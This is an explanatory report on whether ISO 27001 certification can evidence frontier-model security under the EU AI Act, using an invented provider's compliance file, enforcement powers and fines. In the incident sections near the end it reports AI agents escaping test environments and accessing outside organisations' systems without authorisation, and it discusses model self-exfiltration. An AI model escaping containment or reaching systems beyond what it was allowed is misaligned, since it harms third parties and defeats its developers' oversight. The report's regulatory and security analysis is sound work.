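### Yearly audits and six-monthly reports

A signatory must update its Model Report more often than its ISO 27001 auditors visit. The strictest update schedule applies to the most capable models that the signatory itself has on the market, so it covers the hypothetical provider's best model even though competitors have more capable ones.

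| Event | ISO 27001 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Regular check | Surveillance audit every year | Updated Model Report at least every six months for the most capable models |
| Material change | The company informs its certifier, which may wait until the next audit | Update within a reasonable time, or before release if the provider is changing the model deliberately |
| Theft of weights | The company handles it as an incident and corrects the cause | First report to the AI Office within five days of becoming aware |

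Suppose the provider released Model A in November 2025. Updates are due by May 2026, November 2026 and May 2027, and the provider's surveillance audits take place in March 2026 and March 2027. The audit evidence in the November 2026 update will be eight months old. If the provider extends its certificate to the cluster at the March 2027 audit, the May 2027 update will be the first to include the extension.

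The six-monthly rule has exceptions, for instance if the model's capabilities, propensities (roughly, its tendencies) and affordances (roughly, its access to tools) have not changed. But security can deteriorate while the model stays the same. If the provider learns that a contractor's login to the cluster remained open for months, it may still have to provide an update, because the general duty applies whenever there are reasonable grounds to think a change has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. The examples in Measure 7.6 are mostly about the model, so a team that worked only from them could overlook a security lapse like this one.

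A provider can link security checks to its other work so that it doesn't have to rely on memory. METR's example framework schedules lighter evaluations at each doubling of effective training compute, after each phase of later training, and before new teams gain access to the model. The developer then uses the results to choose its safety and security measures. The point before new teams gain access is also a good time to check who can open the weights.

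A signatory has five business days after approving an update to give the AI Office access to it. For a new model, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. In the meantime, it submits an interim report, which must give the reasons for proceeding but need not describe the security measures. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before the AI Office learns in detail how the provider protects it.

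### What providers have published

No large provider appears to have publicly cited ISO 27001 as its means of complying with Article 55(1)(d). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest. OpenAI presents it as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code, and also uses it to comply with a Californian law on frontier AI. The document describes OpenAI's information security programme, whose aims include protecting model weights, as "aligned with ISO 27001" and several related standards. It lists ISO 27001 certification among the company's methods of assurance, alongside red-teaming, penetration tests and SOC 2 audits.

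This is much the same role that Measure 7.3 gives the standard. OpenAI also groups its safeguards in a way similar to Appendix 4, and they include approval by several people for access to weights, limits on the rate of access, and sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. However, the security section does not identify the attackers these safeguards should stop. It also does not connect the certificate to the places where OpenAI stores its weights, and the scope that OpenAI publishes elsewhere lists only products. The framework therefore does not show that auditors have examined the training clusters.

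The certificate should cover OpenAI Ireland Limited's part in protecting OpenAI's models, because that company is their provider in the EU. OpenAI also promises to "determine whether to update" its Model Report every six months and to skip the update if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception is narrower, because it requires that capabilities have not changed, without the qualifier "materially", and also mentions the model's propensities and affordances.

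Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 for the Californian law "and other regulatory requirements". Its announcement mentions the protection of model weights but neither ISO 27001 nor the EU AI Act. Anthropic was more specific about attackers in a May 2025 report, published before the Code was final, which described the security measures for its model Claude Opus 4 as protection against "non-state threat actors". Anthropic also posted its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on its Trust Center, a web page for customers, without making a claim about Article 55.

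Google has kept a single framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases decisions on security levels for model weights, and describes penetration tests and other assessments as the way to find out whether the safeguards work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company has raised its standard for dangerous misuse from RAND's SL2 to "Security Level 2+", which also covers insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The reviewer welcomed the change but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

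Google DeepMind can also accept a lower level of security if it considers the protection adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. Such a match is weak evidence of adequacy, because every company could point to the others and none would improve. The comparison does have some logic, since a thief can steal the least protected of several equivalent models. In July 2026 the AI Office and signatories discussed a related argument, that a provider may go further because competitors have already released unsafe systems. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office wanted providers to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A signatory should therefore be cautious about defending its security mainly by comparison with its rivals.

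Other developers have published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares company frameworks with the Code's commitments. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. For individual models, OpenAI publishes parts of its risk assessments in system cards, and Google DeepMind summarises its safety reports in model cards.

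All of this is what companies choose to make public. A provider may rely much more heavily on ISO 27001 in a Model Report that only the AI Office can read.

### The certificate-only version

The invented provider has signed the Code and is preparing its update for November 2026. A team in a hurry might submit this:

> **Security Goal:** We protect our models against internal and external attackers.
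> **Security measures:** ISO 27001-certified ISMS (certificate attached).
> **Alignment with standards:** ISO/IEC 27001:2022.
> **Substitutes for measures in Appendix 4:** None.

The first three entries are too vague to be of much use. The fourth is false, because the provider uses a substitute for confidential computing on its leased cluster. Nobody who looked only at the certificate would notice the mistake.

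### A claim-by-claim file

The better version starts from what the provider wants the AI Office to believe. Each row contains one claim that could be wrong, the evidence for it, and what is still missing. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Gap | Remedy, with protection until then | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Security Goal suits Model A's abilities | Capability tests; the board's review of likely attackers | Comparison with rival models is six months old | Repeat it before the report goes out | Head of risk |
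| We know where every copy of the weights is | Certified inventory for the API and chat servers | Cluster storage and earlier versions missing | Full register by January; until then, no new copies without the security team's approval | Head of infrastructure |
| Only people who need direct access have it | Access reviews on the product servers, which ISO auditors sampled in March | 31 researchers can open the weights on the cluster | Reduce to six this month; review every six months | Head of infrastructure |
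| One bribed employee cannot copy the weights | Two-person approval on the product servers, which a red team tested | The rule does not apply on the cluster | Extend it by December and cap outgoing data by March; until then, block all large transfers | Head of infrastructure |
| The cluster owner's staff cannot read weights in use | Contract, maintenance records and start-up checks | Nobody has tested this substitute for confidential computing | Outside red team in January; until then, a provider engineer attends all maintenance | Head of security |
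| Nobody can carry usable weights out of the building | Encrypted drives; the cluster owner's certificate and SOC 2 report | Neither document covers searches for unauthorised devices | Joint inspections from December | Supplier manager |
| Model A cannot copy itself to an outside system | Sandbox settings and results of escape tests | One research tool runs outside the sandbox | Switch the tool off until engineers have moved it | Head of research engineering |
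| We would notice a theft and respond | Certified monitoring of the product servers; an exercise in June | Cluster logs do not reach the security team | Connect them by December; until then, check them by hand every day | Head of security |

The provider's own certificate supports three of the eight claims, those on the inventory, the access reviews and the monitoring. In each case, it covers the product servers but not the cluster. The provider loses nothing by saying so, since an official who read the certificate's scope would reach the same conclusion.

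The table goes at the front of the file. Because Measure 7.3 covers all security measures, the provider also attaches its comparison with the 25 objectives and marks which documents support each entry. It then adds the full justification for the substitute and any available reports from outside reviewers.

A lawyer might object to listing open security gaps in the file because the list shows the AI Office where the provider has failed. That risk is real, since a plan to fix a gap later doesn't protect the model's weights now. The Code ties the staging of measures to the model's capabilities, so a provider can't justify a gap by saying the work is unfinished. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop or offer the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. For each open gap, the provider therefore needs either interim protection or an argument that the risk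 is acceptable without it. If it has neither, it should close the gap before proceeding, whether or not the file lists it.

Candour also helps in practice, because the people preparing the file have to find out who can open the weights on the cluster. They probably did not expect to find 31.

The owner of a row is responsible for closing the gap, but someone else should confirm that it is closed. Under Measure 8.1, a provider normally assigns the monitoring of systemic risk to an executive who doesn't run research or product development, and assurance to someone such as the head of internal audit. The provider can add the eight rows to the internal audits it already carries out under its ISMS. The head of internal audit could then report every six months which remedies are late.

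### What a non-signatory would change

A provider that has not signed the Code doesn't have to give the AI Office a Model Report in the Code's format, but it could use most of the same file for its gap analysis.

The main change would be to add a column in which the provider explains why its protection is adequate wherever it differs from the Code. A signatory that skips personnel integrity tests needs an alternative that also validates its safeguards against insiders. A non-signatory may argue that it doesn't need this validation, for instance because only three people can open the weights and every action requires two of them. It has more freedom to argue, but it can't rely on the Code if the AI Office disagrees.

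The provider should also state which attackers it wants to stop, even though Measure 6.1 doesn't bind it. Otherwise, neither the provider nor the AI Office can tell whether a gap matters. The provider should also set its own dates for updating the file. Every six months is a sensible default, and a provider that updates it yearly to match its ISO audits should explain how it will report changes in between.

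Article 78 is part of the Act, so it protects confidential information from signatories and non-signatories alike. A non-signatory should still agree on a secure channel with the AI Office before sending anything, since it may not be able to use the arrangements for Model Reports.

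## How the AI Office checks the evidence

The AI Office can accept a provider's security file, ask for more, or examine the model itself. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little precedent for how officials will treat an ISO 27001 certificate. The legal texts and the first requests for information give some indication.

### Requests for information

Article 91, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission request the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This power clearly covers security arrangements, so an official could ask for the scope document behind an ISO 27001 certificate, the list of people who can access the model weights, or a red team's report.

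Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider's lawyers may send the reply, but the provider remains responsible for its contents.

### Evaluations

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance if the information it requested is insufficient. A provider that answers a security question with only a certificate may therefore give the Office grounds to evaluate its model.

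The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluations to go beyond the usual testing of what a model can do. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission may request access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. With an engineer's login to the invented provider's cluster, an evaluator could see who else can open the weights and check whether the system blocks a large transfer.

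It is less clear how far an evaluator could go. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and the regulation does not mention penetration tests, so a provider could dispute an attempt to break in. It could also argue that a training cluster does not "host" a model under the regulation. That argument would be weak if the cluster stores the weights of a model on the market, as the invented provider's does. The provider should still make sure its lease lets it give evaluators access, because the provider, not the cluster's owner, has the duty to provide it.

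An evaluation also creates a security risk, since each expert with access to the weights could leak them. The Commission must consider experts' security protocols before appointing them. It may require the provider to disable logs that would record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require this. The invented provider uses such logs to detect theft, so it should ask for a written list of the affected machines and dates. It could probably keep its cap on outgoing data, because an evaluator working on the cluster does not need to move the weights out.

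### Required measures and market restrictions

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of action from providers. Point (a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not Article 55, so the Commission cannot use it to ask a provider to repair its cybersecurity. Point (b) covers measures to reduce risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Point (c) lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and requires only that this be necessary and appropriate.

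The Commission could therefore legally ask for a model's withdrawal without an evaluation, but would need one before asking for better access controls. In practice, it would rarely need to start with a withdrawal, because it can discuss the problem with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers on systemic risk. The prospect of a fine gives the provider a reason to offer them.

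The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. An unprotected copy of very dangerous weights could meet this test, but a missing certificate would not, because Article 55 does not require one.

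### Whether officials can inspect the cluster

The powers over general-purpose models in Articles 88 to 94 do not include on-site inspection. Article 75a of the amended Act does allow inspections, but for AI systems, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model. The legal news site Mondaq makes the same distinction, reporting that officials may inspect premises and interview people when they investigate these systems.

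The invented provider's chat product is such a system. Officials could visit the provider's offices to investigate whether the product meets the rules for AI systems, such as the requirement to tell users that they are talking to a machine. They could not plan the visit as an inspection of the training cluster. Article 75a restricts the use of what they collect to the purposes of the Act, and Article 55 is part of the Act, so they could perhaps use evidence of a security problem they came across during the visit.

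An evaluator with remote access can examine logins and network settings but cannot check physical security, such as whether a door is locked or a stranger's device is plugged into a server. The AI Office has to rely on documents for that, including the ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 report of the company that runs the building. A certificate that covers the building in question is therefore more useful to the Office for physical security than for questions an evaluator can check directly.

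### Fines

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Provider | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| The invented provider, €2 billion turnover | €60 million | €60 million |
| A smaller provider, €300 million turnover | €9 million | €15 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine becomes a larger share of turnover as turnover falls, and for the smaller provider it is 5%. Article 99 holds small companies to whichever limit is lower for most other infringements of the Act, but that rule does not apply to fines under Article 101. News reports of fines of up to 7% of turnover, such as one in The Indian Express, include the separate penalties for prohibited AI practices.

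The Commission can fine a provider for inadequate security, for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply, for ignoring a requested measure, or for refusing access to a model. It must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The amount depends on how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, so a fine may be lower than the maximum.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes with evidence. Twenty-one days is enough to correct a misunderstanding about a certificate's scope but too short for a six-week red-team exercise, so the provider needs most of its evidence beforehand.

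The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the infringement if it was a continuing one. If the invented provider leaves its cluster inadequately protected until March 2027, the period runs until March 2032. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of March 2037 (or later if a court case suspends the period). By March 2037, the provider's current certificate will have expired nine years earlier. The provider should therefore keep the audit reports, access lists and test results that show how it protected the model at the time.

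### The incidents before the first requests

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 preceded the first requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Officials told reporters at the end of July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

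Other developers have had similar problems. In September, Google disclosed that one of its models had accessed the systems of three companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

These incidents fit the duties to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents better than they fit Article 55(1)(d), which requires providers to protect the model, because here other organisations needed protection from the model. But an isolated test environment can protect both. It keeps a model away from other companies' systems and makes it harder for the model to copy its own weights to an outside server. If a model gets out of that environment, the provider has reason to doubt its protection against self-exfiltration as well.

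### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that they had already gone out, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late for at least some of them.

Accounts also differ on who received the requests. Borak reports that the Commission contacted more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and training. Mondaq reports that the 30 or more companies received questions about copyright and training data, while the security questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom the Commission did not name. Mondaq's account is more plausible, since the Code's chairs expected at most 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des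 dérives de l'IA?* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients of the requests as a whole.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) gives the fullest account of the security questions. The Commission wanted to know:

- how providers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model
- how they protect the physical infrastructure
- what access they give to outside evaluators, and how they follow up the evaluators' safety recommendations
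- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

These questions are about particular safeguards, not just whether a company has a management system. The question about theft by AI systems is the hardest to answer with ISO 27001 documents, because no control in Annex A clearly covers self-exfiltration.

### Developments to December 2026

On 9 October the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the panel that the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

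Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet had not independently verified the report.

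ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported a second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI incidents. The Commission sent the questions on 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said the AI Office was still analysing the replies to the first requests.

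She also described opening investigations as a possible next step, which suggests that the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by then, despite the headlines in October. By early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any finding or fine under Article 55, so nobody yet knows whether it will accept an ISO 27001 certificate as evidence for any particular safeguard.

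### Whether the Act covers testing

The companies have a possible defence against any finding about these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model is on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exempts the tests, and four members of the European Parliament have called for closing the gap. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman, quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, said the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

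The wording of Article 2(8) favours the lawyers if the model has never been on the market. The article contains no exception for loss of control, and recital 115, which extends protection to the whole lifecycle, cannot override it. The Commission has a better case if the model was already on the market, because the tests did not come before its release. It could also argue that a test that reaches real companies has become "testing in real world conditions", which the exclusion does not cover, although the provider never intended this.

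The dispute over unreleased models may matter less for weight security than it seems. The hypothetical provider stores those models on the same cluster as Model A, which is on the market. It has to secure the cluster to protect Model A, whatever a court decides about the unreleased models.

### Whether an ISO 27001 audit would have examined the failed safeguard

An ISO 27001 auditor would have examined the isolation of the test environments only if the environments were within the certificate's scope, the company had a control on isolation, and the auditor chose those environments for the sample. The company would have such a control either because its risk assessment listed the model as a threat or because it applied Annex A's controls on separating networks and test systems strictly enough.

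There is little public evidence that these conditions were met, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention test environments in what they have published about their certificates.

Even if the auditors had examined the environment, they would probably not have tested whether a capable model could get out of it. A technical test could have found a weakness that the audit missed, though no single test covers everything a model might try.

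### What an incident proves about a certificate

A company whose ISMS meets the standard can still have a safeguard that fails, so an incident does not show that the certifier was wrong to issue the certificate. If the safeguard was outside the certificate's scope, the incident is not evidence about the part of the company that the auditors examined. If it was inside, the certifier has reason to look at how the company assessed the risk and what it corrected afterwards. If the company repeats a mistake it promised to correct, that is a much stronger reason to doubt its ISMS than a single failure.

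An incident is much stronger evidence about a safeguard than a year without one. In an invented example, an official thinks a provider's test environment is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Models break out of a sound environment in 2% of years and out of an unsound one in 30%. A breakout raises the probability that the environment is unsound from 50% to about 94% (0.30 ÷ 0.32). A year without one lowers it only to about 42% (0.70 ÷ 1.68).

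If the provider notices breakouts in only half of the years when they happen, a year without a reported incident lowers the figure only to 46%. This is realistic, since Virkkunen said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. A certificate and a clean record therefore don't prove that a provider's isolation works. The certificate would change the official's estimate only if certified companies were more likely to have sound test environments, and there is no good evidence on whether they are.

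### A certificate-only reply

Suppose the AI Office sends questions like those of August and November 2026 to the hypothetical provider. A hurried team answers each question from the provider's ISO 27001 documents and attaches the certificate.

| Question | Reply | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| How do you prevent people from stealing the model? | "Our ISO 27001-certified ISMS protects our models." | Misleading: 31 researchers can open the weights on a cluster outside the certificate's scope |
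| How do you prevent AI systems from stealing it? | "We apply certified access controls." | Incomplete: leaves out the sandbox, and the research tool that runs outside it |
| How do you protect the physical infrastructure? | "Our data centres are ISO 27001-certified." | Incorrect: the provider's certificate lists two offices and no data centre |
| What access do outside evaluators have? | "Independent auditors review our security every year." | Misleading: the auditors examined the ISMS and did not evaluate the model |
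| How do you monitor the model's use after release? | "Certified controls monitor our systems." | Incomplete: these controls look for intruders, not for customers who misuse the model |
| How many incidents have you had, and what did you change? | "We have a certified incident process." | Incomplete: gives no number and no change |

The provider might argue that nobody was misled, because the attached certificate shows its scope. This argument would help a little with the first reply, but an official should not have to find the correction in an attachment. It would not help with the incomplete replies, because Article 101 also covers missing information.

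Whether an answer is incomplete depends on the request, which must specify the information required. If the AI Office asked only whether the provider holds a security certificate, the certificate alone would be a complete answer. A request for all measures against theft would require much more information.

The provider would also struggle to call the first reply an innocent mistake, because its own security file of November 2026 lists those 31 researchers and the limits of the certificate. An official who has both documents will notice the contradiction and may reasonably suspect negligence. The team could have avoided this by copying the relevant entries from the file, including the gaps.

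### Whether the AI Office can judge the answers

According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The New Indian Express gave a total of around 125 in October. The difference may reflect departures or a different way of counting.

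Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers the staffing far too low for the risks. The Office also supervises some AI systems directly. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December the Office has shared responsibility for enforcing a new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual nude images.

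The AI Office could still plausibly spend more time reviewing a provider's security than the provider's ISO 27001 certifier does. If ten of the 40 people in the safety unit each spent 200 days a year on how providers protect their models, the Office would have about 133 working days a year for each of 15 providers. The invented provider's ISO 27001 auditors spend about 31 days on it over three years, or roughly ten a year. Some of the Office's days would go on legal procedure, and the Commission has not published how it divides the work.

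The European Commission can also get outside help from the Scientific Panel, whose listed areas of expertise include provider cybersecurity, and may appoint panel members directly as evaluators. Finding independent experts could be harder, because the Commission must take into account any contracts an expert has had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months, and many people who understand the security of large AI clusters have probably worked for a provider.

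Access may be a bigger constraint than staff. Boursorama reports that the American government had restricted distribution of Anthropic's model Mythos outside the United States, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated for months before it could test the model. Those talks began before the Commission could demand access, but an EU official thought the same could happen again. Fining a provider is of limited use if its own government forbids it to cooperate.

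The AI Office can probably find the faults in a reply that contains only a certificate with little more than a careful reading of the certificate's scope and a few follow-up questions. Checking a detailed file is harder. An official can read that two people must approve every copy of the weights, but needs an evaluator with access to the cluster, or a credible outside test, to find out whether one person could get around the rule.
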